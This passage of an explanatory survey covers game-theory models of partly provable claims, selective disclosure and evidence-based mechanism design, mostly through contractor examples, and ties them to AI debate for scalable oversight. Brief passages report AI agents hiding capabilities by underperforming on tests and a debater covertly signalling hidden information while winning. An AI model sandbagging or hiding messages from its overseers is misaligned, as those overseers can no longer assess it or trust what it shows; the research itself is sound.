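# Honesty and disclosure in debates where claims can only partly be proved

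## Claims that can only partly be proved

A claim is partially verifiable when the person making it can prove some of it and the listener has to take the rest on trust. Most contested claims are partially verifiable. For example, a defendant may have receipts for only half of an evening, and a firm may have audited accounts for last year but only a forecast for the next. Economists have studied the problem since the 1980s using game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. The examples in Lipman and Seppi's *Partial Provability in Communication Games* (1992) include advertising, lobbying, trials, political debates and contests for control of companies. AI safety researchers later encountered a similar problem, in which two AI systems argue before a human who knows less than either.

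All these settings raise the questions of what an informed party will reveal, withhold, or misstate, and when a rival who can expose a lie can make lying not worth the risk.

### Who decides, who speaks, and what they can say

The judge, also called the receiver, the principal or the verifier, is the less informed party who makes the decision. A speaker is an informed party who wants a particular decision, and two speakers with opposed aims are called debaters. The state, written θ, is the fact in question, which the speakers know and the judge does not. A speaker's type is everything it privately knows or holds, including documents.

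A contractor has finished an extension to a house and wants the last instalment. The owner is the judge, and she cannot see inside the walls. The town's inspector issues an interim certificate if the frame is sound, and a final certificate if the wiring is sound as well. There are three possible states: the frame and wiring are both sound (S), only the frame is sound (F), or the frame is bad (N). The contractor wants the money in every state, but the owner wants to pay only in S.

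The message set M(θ) is the list of messages a speaker can send when the truth is θ. Cheap talk is a message that appears on every such list. "The work is excellent" is available in S, F and N alike, so it proves nothing by itself. It also conveys no information here, because if some sentence were enough to release the money, contractors of all three types would say it. (Cheap talk can still carry information where the two sides want similar things.) Hard evidence is a message available only in some states, so showing it rules out the others, as the final certificate rules out F and N.

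At the opposite extreme from cheap talk, a speaker can always prove everything it knows. *From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) uses the classical version of this assumption, in which the speaker may make any statement of the form "my type is in the set m", provided the set contains its type. It can name its exact type, a wide range of types, or the whole range, which amounts to silence. Its statements must be true but may leave things out. Under some conditions, a judge who assumes the worst about silence can push such a speaker into revealing all it knows, an effect called unraveling.

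Partially verifiable claims fall between those that can be fully proved and those that cannot be proved at all. Often the available proof is too coarse. *Covert learning and disclosure*, a 2023 paper, gives the example of third-party certificates that come only in broad grades. If a laboratory certifies concrete only as stronger than 20, 30 or 40 units, a contractor whose concrete measures 38 can prove no more than "above 30". Sometimes people can hide evidence but not fake it. A contractor who has a certificate can pass for one who doesn't by withholding it, but the reverse is impossible. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) applies the same asymmetry to AI agents, which can hide a capability by underperforming on a test but cannot necessarily fake one they lack.

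### Two ways to model the limit

Green and Laffont (1986), in *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design*, let a speaker's true type determine which messages it can send. In the simplest version of their model, each message is a claim to be a certain type. A speaker of type θ can claim to be only the types in the set M(θ), so some lies are impossible.

Bull and Watson (2002), in *Hard Evidence and Mechanism Design*, started from documents and objects instead. Their example is an archaeologist who may or may not have found a rare coin. He can show the coin only if he has it, and even then he can hide it. Nobody can search every place where he might keep it, so only he can decide whether to show it, and the judge can only choose how to respond. In this kind of model, each type θ has a set of available evidence, E(θ). Schweighofer-Kodritsch and Strausz (2023), in *Principled Mechanism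 Design with Evidence*, state that an item e proves only that the speaker's type is one of those that have e available. The interim certificate, for example, proves "F or S". Showing no evidence proves nothing, since every type can do that.

The contractor's case fits both styles:

| True type | What the contractor can show, E(θ) | Types it can report, M(θ) |
|---|---|---|
| S | nothing, interim certificate, final certificate | N, F, S |
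| F | nothing, interim certificate | N, F |
| N | nothing | N |

The right-hand column follows from the middle one. Each type's best evidence is whatever proves the most: the final certificate for S, the interim certificate for F, and no certificate for N. A contractor may report a type if, and only if, it holds that type's best evidence. A contractor of type F holds the best evidence for both F and N, so it may report either, but not S. The owner must enforce these limits on reports. If the owner asked "which type are you?" and accepted any answer, a contractor of type N would reply "S", and the certificates would make no difference. Schweighofer-Kodritsch and Strausz use a two-type example of this kind to show why the revelation principle, the usual justification for studying only honest type reports, must be applied with care when evidence is involved.

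The translation depends on every type being able to present one item, or one bundle, that proves as much as all its evidence together. Bull and Watson call this condition normality, and they give a three-type case without it. Suppose separate inspectors certify a contractor's frame and wiring, and the hearing leaves time for only one document. Type X has only the frame certificate, type Z has only the wiring certificate, and type Y has both. If the owner wants to pay X and Y but not Z, Y must show the frame certificate, because Z could copy a Y who showed the wiring certificate. If she wants to pay Y and Z but not X, Y must show the wiring certificate. No single document distinguishes Y from both X and Z, so a model in which Y reports "Y" would exaggerate what the judge can achieve. Bull and Watson suggest that time limits may be one practical reason why normality fails, which matters for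 debates because speaking time is short.

The translation can also leave out evasive answers. Suppose two types each have a document that identifies them, and also share a vague one. In the model of type reports, neither can lie. With documents, either can show the vague one instead, and if the two types want opposite decisions, one of them will have a reason to do so whatever the judge decides on seeing it. Bull and Watson fix this by adding one extra report that means roughly "no comment", provided there is some evidence that every type can show. The contractor's case doesn't need the extra report, since the owner can treat any evasion as a report of N.

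### Lying, withholding and misleading

A contractor of type F who tells the owner that the wiring passed is lying. The definition in Sobel's *Lying and Deception in Games* (2019) fits these models. Each message has an accepted meaning, which is a set of states, and the message is a lie if the true state is not in that set. Loosely, a lie is a statement the speaker believes to be false, and the two definitions agree here because the speaker knows the state. Philosophers often also require an intention to deceive, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* reports that no definition is universally accepted. Sobel leaves intention out, so a lie can be identified without first determining how the listener interpreted it.

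Withholding means keeping back evidence without claiming anything false. A contractor who says "the frame passed inspection" but doesn't show a report of bad wiring has told the truth, but not what Sobel calls the whole truth.

Things get murkier when a speaker shows genuine evidence that does not represent the rest. Say a laboratory has tested six samples of the contractor's concrete, four passed, and the contractor hands over those four reports. Each is authentic. Yet the set as a whole invites a conclusion that all six would not support. Sobel's account of deception handles this well, because it turns on the judge's beliefs and not on the words. A message m is deceptive if the speaker could have sent another message, n, that would have left the judge closer to the truth:

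μ(· | m) = p · μ(· | n) + (1 − p) · ρ, with p < 1

Here μ(· | m) is what the judge believes after m, n leaves the true state some probability, and ρ is a belief that gives it none. Suppose the concrete is in fact weak. Seeing all six reports would have left the owner 60% sure that it is weak, but seeing only the four good ones leaves her 30% sure. The second belief is an equal mixture of the first and certainty that the concrete is fine, so p is one half and the selection is deceptive, although it contains no lie. A judge who knows that contractors hide bad results will discount good ones, but may still be misled. Bull and Watson (2018), in *Statistical Evidence and the Problem of Robust Litigation*, find that hard evidence may mislead a court when the litigant's private information is strong compared with what the evidence suggests at face value.

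A speaker may be unable to prove a true claim. The contractor may have built a sound extension but have no certificate because the inspector never came. "The wiring is fine" is then true, but the owner hears exactly what a liar would have told her. A speaker's type therefore has to include the speaker's evidence as well as knowledge, since two contractors can face the same state and have different evidence to show. Most of the models take this evidence as given, though some recent work does not. For example, *Mechanism design for acquisition of/stochastic evidence* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2026) studies speakers who have to acquire it.

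To refute a claim is to show evidence that could not exist if the claim were true. Another example in Bull and Watson's earlier paper shows how much whether a false claim can be refuted can depend on who speaks first. In a building-trade version of it, an arbitrator will award the contractor its fee if the work has only one fault, in the frame or in the wiring, but not if it has both. The owner's surveyor holds a report on each fault that exists, but may present only one. If the work has both faults and the contractor admits to only one, the surveyor responds with the report on the other, so the contractor gains nothing by lying.

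If both sides must file at the same time, the contractor might admit only the wiring fault while the surveyor alleges two faults and attaches the wiring report. Either the contractor or the surveyor could be lying, and the arbitrator cannot tell which. Bull and Watson prove that no rule based on simultaneous filings gives the right award in every state.

### Equilibrium, commitment and the right decision

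An equilibrium is a set of strategies, together with beliefs that fit them, in which no party gains by changing only its own strategy. In the game that Ali and colleagues study, this means the speaker sends whichever available message serves it best, and the judge takes the best action given her beliefs. She must assign zero probability to states that the evidence rules out, and her beliefs must follow from the speaker's strategy by the ordinary rules of probability.

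One game can have several equilibria, and the judge can do much better in some than in others. In the first contractor example, suppose that six in ten such contractors are of type S. Compared with refusing to pay, the owner gains £1,000 by paying for sound work and loses £1,000 by paying for anything else. In one equilibrium, type S contractors show the final certificate and the owner pays only those who show it, so she gains £600 on average. In another, nobody shows anything and she pays everyone. She then gains £200 on average, which is better than refusing everyone, and no contractor has a reason to show the certificate because she pays without it.

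Commitment is the judge's ability to bind herself to a rule before hearing any argument. An owner secures the £600 if she can announce "no final certificate, no payment" and keep to it when a plausible contractor turns up without a certificate. Without commitment, she may end up paying everyone, because paying looks better than refusing when the time comes to decide. However, Ali and colleagues point to work on settings where the judge does just as well without commitment.

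The equilibrium in which everyone collects the money also shows why a truthful report, full disclosure and a correct decision need separate names, since a rule that rewards one does not necessarily produce the others. No contractor has said anything false, but those with certificates have withheld them, and the owner pays wrongly four times in ten. Sobel mentions letters of recommendation that overstate a candidate's abilities to readers who fully expect it. The letters contain lies, but the readers discount them and decide correctly. A contractor whom the inspector never visited has no certificate to show, so it can disclose everything it has and still lose money it has earned.

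### Why the question arises for AI debate

Scalable oversight means supervising an AI system on tasks that its supervisor cannot fully check. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that carries out a whole social science research project, with dozens of choices of data and method that even an expert would struggle to review. One proposal is to have a second AI system argue against the first and let a human decide. The human can check a quotation against its source, or whether a single step follows from the one before, but cannot audit the whole argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes a dispute over a complicated change to a program that depends on which version of a library is in use, which the judge can settle without understanding the change. Unlike the house owner, who lacks proof because some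 certificates do not exist, the judge of an AI debate may well have a complete argument that is far too long to read. The debaters can therefore assert almost anything, and only the few statements that the judge checks work like hard evidence.

Even when the verdict is sound, debaters have some control over what else the judge learns. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) analyses a mathematical model in which one debater reports a probability at each step of a computation and the other may challenge it. The judge has to tolerate small errors, so the first debater can nudge each figure up or down to signal an unrelated hidden fact and still win. Each nudge reveals little, but the total information revealed can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. The paper measures the information in the transcript, which a human judge might never notice or might misread.

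## When a single speaker discloses everything, and when silence pays

In the last section's example, contractors with certificates could withhold them because the owner was willing to pay everyone the same amount. Silence is harder to sustain when the payment rises with the judge's opinion of the speaker. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published an argument for what is called the unraveling effect, in which a speaker in that position discloses all its evidence, however bad.

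### How silence unravels

A contractor is bidding for a job and has an inspector's grade for its last job. The grade is a whole number from 1 to 5, each equally likely. The client, who is the judge here, knows that the contractor has a grade but sees it only if the contractor shows it. She will pay £1,000 for each point of quality she expects.

If no contractor showed its grade, the client would expect a 3 and pay £3,000. A contractor with a 5 can get £5,000 by showing its grade, so it does. A silent contractor must then have a grade from 1 to 4, which averages 2.5, so the client pays £2,500. A contractor with a 4 can now get more by showing its grade, so it does too. The remaining grades average 2, so a contractor with a 3 also discloses. Silence then means a 1 or a 2 and earns £1,500, so a contractor with a 2 discloses as well. Only a contractor with a 1 remains, and it gets £1,000 whether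 or not it shows its grade, because the client can infer the grade from its silence.

A client who can follow the reasoning assumes from the start that a silent contractor has a 1, so the others disclose immediately and the rounds don't have to take place.

Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) gives a shorter proof, which he says is essentially Grossman's. A salesman can hide or blur the data about a product but can't misreport it. He can always prove exactly what he has, so he never lets the buyer underestimate the product. She understands his strategy, so her estimates must be right on average. Since they are never too low, they can't be too high either. The salesman therefore reveals everything relevant to her decision. If he claims that the product "meets or exceeds" a standard, she concludes that it only just meets the standard.

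The proof excludes equilibria in which the buyer ignores everything the salesman says, so that he has no reason to say anything useful. Milgrom rejects these because the buyer would have to ignore precise evidence that she would want to use once she saw it.

### What the argument needs

The client must know that the contractor has a grade, and the contractor must be able to prove exactly what it is, at no cost. She must also know which way the contractor wants to push her opinion, and she must be sceptical enough if the contractor stays silent.

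One reason to stay silent is the cost of disclosure. If the inspector charges £1,000 to release a grade, there is an equilibrium in which contractors with a 1 or a 2 stay silent and receive £1,500. The contractor with a 2 would net only £1,000 by proving its grade, while the contractor with a 3 nets £2,000 and so pays the fee. Ali and colleagues list disclosure costs among the known obstacles to unraveling.

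If proof is coarse, unraveling separates speakers only as finely as the proof does. If an inspector certifies only "3 or better", the client pays £4,000 to everyone with a certificate and £1,500 to everyone without one.

The premise about aims is easier to overlook. Suppose a manager wants strong workers in the warehouse and weaker ones at the desk, but each group prefers the other job. If she sends anyone who won't disclose their strength to the desk, the strong workers keep quiet, and if she sends them to the warehouse, the weaker ones do. If she tosses a coin instead, both groups keep quiet, because disclosure would put them in the job they don't want. Ali and colleagues use a case like this to show that full disclosure can fail when there is no "worst" type for the judge to assume.

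Finally, the judge may not be sceptical. A naive client, who reads nothing into silence, pays a silent contractor the overall average of £3,000. Suppose contractors with a 1 or a 2 are staying silent, and a contractor thinks its client is equally likely to be naive or fully sceptical. Silence then brings £3,000 from a naive client or £1,500 from a sceptical one, an average of £2,250. That is more than the contractor with a 2 can get by proving its grade, so it stays silent.

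### When the speaker may have nothing to show

The remaining premise, that the speaker certainly has evidence, is the most likely to fail in practice. Milgrom acknowledges that his model takes verification to an extreme, because the buyer can in effect check the statement "I have reported everything I know." Dye relaxed this premise in 1985, as Jiang (2019) describes in *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces*. In Dye's model, the speaker may have no evidence, and a speaker who has some can pretend to have none.

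Suppose quality is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, and a speaker has proof of its quality with probability q. The judge's payment equals the quality she expects. In equilibrium, speakers with proof disclose if their quality is above a threshold t and stay silent if it is below. A speaker with proof of quality exactly t must be indifferent between disclosing and staying silent, so silence must also earn a payment of t.

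The silent speakers are a mixture. A share 1 − q of all speakers have no proof, and their quality averages 1/2. A further share qt have proof but hide it, and their quality averages t/2. The average over both groups has to equal t:

[(1 − q) · 1/2 + qt · t/2] / [(1 − q) + qt] = t

Multiplying out gives qt² + 2(1 − q)t − (1 − q) = 0, and the positive solution is

t = (√(1 − q) − (1 − q)) / q

When q is 3/4, the threshold is 1/3. A quarter of all speakers have no proof and another quarter hide theirs, so half are silent. The judge values a silent speaker at 1/3, which is too low for those without proof, whose average quality is 1/2, and too high for those hiding proof, whose average is 1/6.

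As q approaches 1, the threshold falls to zero and unraveling returns, but slowly. Even if 99% of speakers have proof, those with quality below about 0.09 still hide it. The share of all speakers who hide evidence is qt, or √(1 − q) − (1 − q), which is highest at q = 3/4. Below that point, fewer speakers have evidence to hide, and above it, listeners are suspicious enough of silence that more speakers disclose.

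The judge is right on average in this model, because the value she assigns to silence is correct for the silent group as a whole. But her estimates of individuals are less accurate than they would be if everyone with proof had to show it. At q = 3/4, her average squared error is 1/27, compared with 1/48 under mandatory disclosure.

A similar thing happens when the speaker always runs a test but the test is sometimes inconclusive. In an example from *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, a seller announces high quality when he finds it and says nothing when he finds low quality, so that the buyer can't tell a bad result from an inconclusive one.

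The judge may also not know how much evidence there is. Jiang's example is a hedge fund that trades privately before it opens to outside investors. The manager can show recent returns and leave out earlier ones, and investors don't know when trading began. If the weekly returns were low, low, high, high, low, high, the most flattering record starts in the third week, with three high returns and one low. However long a record he shows, he may have left out a worse period before it.

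In Jiang's equilibrium, managers sometimes include early losses that they could have cut. If every manager whose record looks bad from every starting point showed nothing instead, investors would think so poorly of an empty record that a manager with only slightly more low returns than high ones would prefer to show everything.

### Choosing one true observation from many

A speaker often has more evidence than the judge has time to hear, and must choose which part to show. Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only k of a salesman's N observations. He finds an equilibrium in which the salesman reports the k most favourable, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. The salesman says nothing false and the buyer fully allows for the selection, but she still doesn't learn what the other observations were.

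When a speaker has more evidence to choose from, the listener can end up better or worse informed. Suppose sound work passes a certain spot test half the time and bad work passes it one time in ten. The contractor may show the client one result, and the client starts out thinking that sound and bad work are equally likely. If the contractor has run one test, the client judges the work correctly 70% of the time. If he has run three and can pick the best, she is right about 80% of the time, because sound work rarely fails all three, so the lack of a pass is stronger evidence of bad work. With ten tests her accuracy falls to about 67%, and with fifty it is barely better than a coin toss, because even bad work almost always passes at least once in fifty tests.

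Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*. In their model, the speaker sees N noisy signals and may disclose up to K of them. As N grows with K fixed, the link between the truth and the judge's action can strengthen at first, but it eventually weakens to nothing. Raising K with N fixed makes communication more informative.

In these models the speaker wants the judge's estimate to be as high as possible. *Communicating with Anecdotes* (Haghtalab, Immorlica and colleagues, 2022) shows that a much milder conflict of interest can also destroy information. The speaker has n true observations scattered around the state, called anecdotes, and must send exactly one. Both sides want the judge's action to follow the truth, but the speaker wants it shifted by a fixed amount. For instance, a politician might want an investor to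 be slightly more optimistic about the economy than the figures justify.

Say the investor expects the politician's chosen figure to be 1 point too high, and subtracts 1. The politician would like her estimate to be 0.2 too high, so he looks for a figure 1.2 above the truth. If she learns to subtract 1.2, he looks for one 1.4 above, and so on. This would never end if he had a figure at every level, but figures become scarcer further from the truth. Eventually the closest one he can find falls short of his target. The process settles when the average shortfall equals the gap between the two sides' preferences:

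r − δ = M_S − M_R

Here r is how far the politician aims above his best estimate of the truth, and δ is how far his figure exceeds the truth on average. M_S and M_R are the shifts that the speaker and the judge would each like. The investor subtracts δ, so on average the politician doesn't shift her estimate.

He does make her less well informed. With many anecdotes to choose from, he sends one close to the most extreme, even though he almost certainly has another that would reveal the truth almost exactly. Suppose he knows the truth and has 100 anecdotes spread around it in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The nearest will typically be about 0.01 from the truth. The highest will be about 2.5 above it on average. She can subtract that average, but she can't correct for the variation from one batch to the next, which is about 0.4.

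An investor may therefore do better with a less knowledgeable speaker who shares her preferences than with a well-informed one who doesn't. Haghtalab and colleagues find that this can happen when extreme anecdotes are relatively common, because the well-informed speaker can easily find them. They also find that a speaker that could commit in advance, as a newspaper with a reputation might, would send the most informative anecdote however much its preferences differed from the investor's.

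### When nobody gains from being fully known

Unraveling starts because the best type in any silent group wants to disclose, but in many negotiations no type does. If a buyer proves exactly how much she values a product, the seller can charge her that amount, and she gains nothing from the trade.

Ali and colleagues study settings like this, where a speaker never strictly gains from full disclosure. They also assume that every message has a worst-case type for the judge to suspect, and that payoffs satisfy a continuity condition. They compare disclosure with information design, in which a speaker commits to a scheme for releasing information before learning its type. Their main theorem is that for any average payoffs such a scheme can give the two sides, the disclosure game has an equilibrium with payoffs arbitrarily close to them.

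In a simple case, a buyer's value is equally likely to be anything from £0 to £1,000, the product costs nothing to make, and the seller names a price after hearing what the buyer discloses. At least four equilibria are possible:

| What the buyer proves about her value | Buyer's average gain | Seller's average revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Its exact amount | £0 | £500 |
| Nothing | £125 | £250 |
| Whether it is above or below £500 | £156 | £313 |
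| Whether it is in the top half, the next quarter, the next eighth, and so on | £167 | £333 |

In the second row the seller charges £500 to everyone. In the third he charges £500 to buyers in the upper half and £250 to those in the lower half, and both sides do better than with silence. The same threat supports all four equilibria. If a buyer makes a statement that isn't part of the equilibrium, the seller assumes that she has the highest value consistent with that statement and sets the price to match, so she gains nothing by making it. She also can't falsely claim to be in the lower half.

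The theorem requires a continuous range of types, or a finite list in which no single type is too common. When the value can be only high or low, some schemes require high-value buyers to split between two messages, which they will do only if both messages lead to the same price.

With so many equilibria, the effect of allowing disclosure is hard to predict. Ali and colleagues apply this to health insurance, where people worry that allowing customers to disclose genetic test results would in effect force them to. In 2008, the US Congress banned health insurers from basing contracts on such results. In the model, voluntary disclosure can bring customers close to their best possible outcome or leave them worse off than a ban would.

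Assuming that speakers lean slightly towards the truth narrows the possibilities. In a truth-leaning equilibrium, a speaker shows all its evidence whenever it loses nothing by doing so, and the judge takes unexpected disclosures at face value. This rules out the second and third rows in the pricing game. A buyer who values the product at £200 gains nothing by staying silent when the price is £500, so she may as well prove her value, and the seller makes a sale he would otherwise have missed. Jiang uses the same assumption to discard an equilibrium in which fund managers never show anything because investors treat every disclosed return as a sign that worse ones came before it. Truth-leaning equilibria are also relevant to whether a judge gains from committing to a rule, which the next section covers.

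### Are people sceptical enough of silence?

In a simple laboratory game described in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), speakers disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many judges were not suspicious enough of what they hadn't seen, at least without repeated feedback. The researchers also asked participants what they expected others to do. Speakers who withheld more tended to expect more lenient judges, and on average speakers' expectations were accurate. Many speakers therefore seem to have understood their audience well, so the lack of full disclosure was not simply a failure to think the game through.

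Montero and Sheth (2019), in *Naivety about hidden information*, likewise report that earlier research found insufficient scepticism, which they describe as the reason unraveling fails. The pattern also appears outside the laboratory, since Farina and colleagues cite field studies that found excessive concealment in nutrition labels and restaurant hygiene grades.

Partial disclosure also seems to mislead judges. In *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, speakers could reveal some attributes of a product and not others. The speakers expected judges to become more suspicious of the undisclosed attributes, particularly when they had disclosed only one. The judges did not become more suspicious, and so failed to see that a speaker's choice to disclose one attribute is evidence about the others.

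Extra public information can make the problem worse. *When Public Signals Backfire*, a 2026 working paper, models partly naive judges who see a public signal related to the speaker's private information. The contractor in the earlier example thinks its client is as likely to be naive as sceptical. Suppose a good review raises what a naive client would pay a silent contractor from £3,000 to £4,500. Even if a sceptical client ignores the review, a contractor can now expect £3,250 on average by staying silent when everyone graded 3 or below does the same, so a contractor with a 3 stays silent too. In the paper's laboratory test, speakers disclosed less as the public signal became more favourable, and judges' guesses about silent speakers moved towards the signal. Judges could end up knowing less than they would have without the signal.

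Farina and colleagues ran the most direct test of selection by having participants play their game of N signals and K disclosures. The speaker knew the state and wanted the judge to guess high, while the judge tried to guess correctly. There were six versions of the game, with K set to 1 or 3 and N set to K, 10 or 50. When N equals K, the speaker can hide evidence but has no larger pool to choose from. When N is 50, the speaker can nearly always find K favorable signals to disclose.

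Speakers broadly did what the theory predicts. They often hid bad signals when N equalled K, and switched to picking good ones when they had more to choose from. Many played the exact equilibrium strategy most of the time. Judges adjusted in the right direction, giving less credit to the same evidence when it came from a larger pool, but their guesses were still too high in all six versions. Their errors were comparatively small when the evidence had not been selected, and larger when the speaker had hidden signals or picked favourable ones. Those two larger errors were similar in size, but picking did more damage overall because it was far more common. These judges also knew how many signals the speaker had. Outside a laboratory, judges often don't know this number, which they need to discount the evidence they see.

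A minority of speakers, whom Farina and colleagues call deception averse, did not behave as the theory predicts. They showed their best signals when the state was high, but when it was low they held back good signals that might have misled the judge. Every signal they could have shown was genuine, so they were avoiding deception in Sobel's sense rather than lies. Their restraint made speakers as a group more informative than the equilibrium predicts, especially when N was large.

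Requiring speakers to show exactly K signals has almost no effect when N is large, because they already fill every slot with good news. When N equals K, the rule does force out hidden evidence, but simulations by Farina and colleagues suggest that its overall effect could be good or bad. The judge can learn something about the state from how deception-averse speakers conceal evidence, and the rule would prevent that concealment.

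## Why rewarding honest reports is not always the best rule

A judge who can announce a rule in advance has many to choose from. She could ask for a single document, hold several rounds of questions, or toss a coin over doubtful cases. Economists usually narrow the search with the revelation principle. According to this principle, whatever a judge can achieve with any rule, she can also achieve with one under which speakers report their types and no type gains by reporting falsely, so she only has to compare rules that reward honest reports. The principle holds when speakers can say whatever they like, but it can fail when they can prove only part of what they claim.

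### The step in the proof that can fail

Take any rule, and write g(m) for the judge's decision after message m. Type θ sends whichever message serves it best, φ(θ), and gets the decision g(φ(θ)). Now suppose the judge announces a new rule: "Tell me your type, and I will decide as I would have done after the message you used to send." A report of θ then leads to the decision

f(θ) = g(φ(θ))

Honest speakers get the same decision as under the old rule. If type θ reports θ′ instead, it gets g(φ(θ′)). It could have had that decision under the old rule by sending φ(θ′), but it preferred to send φ(θ), so it gains nothing by lying.

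This argument assumes that θ was able to send φ(θ′), which is true if every type can send every message. But when messages are evidence, θ may be able to report θ′ even though it could not send φ(θ′), the message θ′ sent under the old rule. The new rule then lets θ obtain a decision it could not obtain before, and θ may well lie to get it.

Green and Laffont identified the condition that closes this gap, which they called the nested range condition:

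if θ′ is in M(θ), then M(θ) contains all of M(θ′)

Under this condition, if you can pass for someone, you can also pass for anyone that person can pass for. Suppose type θ can report θ′. The message φ(θ′) is in M(θ′), so by the condition it is also in M(θ). Type θ could therefore have sent it under the old rule, and the proof holds. The contractor with interim and final certificates satisfies the condition because each type can pass for every type below it.

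*Project selection with partially verifiable information* (Goel and Hann-Caruthers, 2020) studies a case where the condition holds and makes the best rule easy to describe. A firm must choose one of two projects. Its manager knows how profitable each one is and has his own favourite. He can understate a project's profit by hiding evidence, but he can't overstate it. The best rule always allows one project and allows the other only if the manager proves that its profit reaches a cutoff. The manager then picks the allowed project he prefers. He has no reason to hide good evidence, because showing it can only give him more options.

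If the manager's tastes are unrelated to profit, the cutoff is the average profit. Suppose each project's profit is equally likely to be anything from £0 to £1 million. The cutoff is then £500,000, and the firm earns £562,500 on average. It would earn £500,000 if the manager could claim anything, and about £667,000 if it could see the profits itself.

Researchers disagree about how often the condition holds. Singh and Wittman (2001), in *Implementation with partial verification*, suggest that it may be too restrictive, while Bull and Watson argue that normality, the corresponding condition on documents, is common in practice. The condition holds when speakers are limited only by which documents they have and have time to show them all, because a speaker who has all of another's documents can imitate anyone the other can. It is more likely to fail when speakers can stretch the truth by a limited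 amount, or when they have time to show only some of their evidence.

### A rule that needs one type to report falsely

Suppose a contractor's work deserves a grade of 1, 2 or 3. An inspector visits once and grades the work by how it looks. The contractor can leave the surface as it is or polish it, which makes the work look one grade better. A contractor whose work deserves a 1 can therefore get a certificate for a 1 or a 2, one whose work deserves a 2 can get a 2 or a 3, and one whose work deserves a 3 can get only a 3:

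M(1) = {1, 2}, M(2) = {2, 3}, M(3) = {3}

Green and Laffont used these message sets to show how the revelation principle fails. Every contractor wants approval, but the owner wants to approve only types 2 and 3. The nested range condition fails because type 1 can pass for type 2 and type 2 for type 3, but type 1 can't pass for type 3.

No rule that rewards honest reports gives the owner what she wants. To approve an honest type 2, she must approve a certificate for a 2. But type 1 can get that certificate by polishing, so she approves type 1 as well.

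Suppose instead that she approves only contractors with a certificate for a 3. Type 3 has one, type 2 polishes its work and gets one, and type 1 can't get one however hard it polishes. She approves exactly the contractors she wanted to, and this works because type 2 reports a grade it doesn't deserve.

If the owner insists on honest reports here, the certificates don't help her. Under an honest rule, type 1 must do at least as well as type 2, or it would report a 2, and type 2 must do at least as well as type 3 for the same reason. The owner wants the opposite order, so the best she can do is treat everyone alike, approving all of them if good work is more common than bad and none otherwise. If the three types are equally common, she approves everyone and is wrong a third of the time, as she would be without certificates.

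### Separating the claim from the evidence

In the example, a certificate represents both what the contractor claims and what the contractor can prove. Several economists have replied that the revelation principle fails only because the model merges the two.

Strausz (2017), in *Mechanism Design with Partially Verifiable Information*, reworks the same example with two separate messages. The contractor first states its type, which is cheap talk. The owner's rule then specifies both a decision and a certificate that the contractor must produce to get it:

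| What the contractor claims | Certificate it must produce | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| "My work deserves a 1" | 1 | refuse |
| "My work deserves a 2" | 3 | approve |
| "My work deserves a 3" | 3 | approve |

A type 1 that claims to be a type 2 must produce a certificate for a 3, which it can't do. Every type can now state its grade honestly without being worse off, and the owner still approves only types 2 and 3. Strausz proves that the revelation principle holds for any kind of evidence if a decision includes the evidence that the speaker must present. Schweighofer-Kodritsch and Strausz (2025) reach a similar conclusion by applying Roger Myerson's more general 1982 version of the principle.

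Bull and Watson had already proved a related result for evidence that a speaker can't be forced to show. If the judge can achieve a decision at all, she can achieve it with a rule under which each speaker states its type honestly and presents some suitable evidence. The result requires no condition on the evidence, but the evidence that should accompany a claim may depend on the judge's aims, as it did for the contractor who held separate frame and wiring certificates and had time to show only one.

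The same evidence can support the same claim under every rule only if the evidence is normal, meaning that each type can present something that proves as much as all its evidence together. The polishing example fails this test because there is only one inspection. If the inspector came twice, a type 2 contractor could get a 2 before polishing and a 3 afterwards. No other type could produce both results, so the contractor could prove its true grade whatever the owner's goal.

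According to Strausz, a judge who can't force speakers to show particular evidence needs two other powers. One is to accept extra words alongside the evidence. Suppose the owner has two equally attractive follow-up jobs and wants type 2 to have one and type 3 the other. Both must show a 3 to distinguish themselves from type 1, so she can't tell them apart from the certificate alone. If she also lets them say "a" or "b", neither has a reason to choose the wrong word.

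Her other power is to rule out some messages, which she can usually do by attaching a bad outcome to them. When every contractor wants approval, she can stop the good ones from showing a 2 by refusing anyone who does.

When types want different things, one outcome may not deter them all, as with the vague document that two types shared in the first section. Strausz shows that the judge can still succeed if she can refuse such a document, so that each type has to show the one that identifies it. He acknowledges that rules that force speakers to present evidence may be too coercive in practice, and cites the right to remain silent as one legal limit on them.

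### Whether type 2 has been honest

Whether the type 2 contractor has lied depends on what its certificate means. If showing a 3 means "my work deserves a 3", the contractor has lied in Sobel's sense, because the accepted meaning of the message is false. But we can also take a document to prove only that the speaker is one of the types able to produce it. On that reading, a certificate for a 3 means "my work deserves a 2 or a 3", which is true. The owner reads it this way and makes the right decision.

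The difference still matters to other people. A later buyer of the house who doesn't know the owner's rule might believe the certificate and overestimate the work. A type 2 contractor that refuses on principle to polish its work loses an approval it deserves. If a quarter of type 2 contractors refuse, the owner turns away that quarter.

A separate claim helps with both problems, since the contractor can state its true grade next to the certificate, and everyone understands why it got a 3. But the rule doesn't make the contractor do so, because a type 2 contractor that claims a 3 gets the same approval as one that admits to a 2. Honest claims therefore depend on contractors telling the truth when they gain nothing by lying.

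A slight dislike of lying would be enough to settle that. It would not fix the rule that approves an honest certificate for a 2, because type 1 would accept a small discomfort to get approval. Slight preferences for honesty can do much more when several people know the truth. *Implementation with Evidence* (Kartik and Tercieux, 2011) shows that a judge facing three or more informed parties can secure the right decision in every state if at least one of them has even a tiny aversion to false reports and, for any outcome, at least two of them would prefer a different one.

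### Finding the best rule can be intractable

With three types, trial and error is enough to find the best rule. In *Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification*, Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer (2021) ask whether a computer could find it when there are many types. They consider cases such as loan and university applications, where all applicants want the same result whatever their merits.

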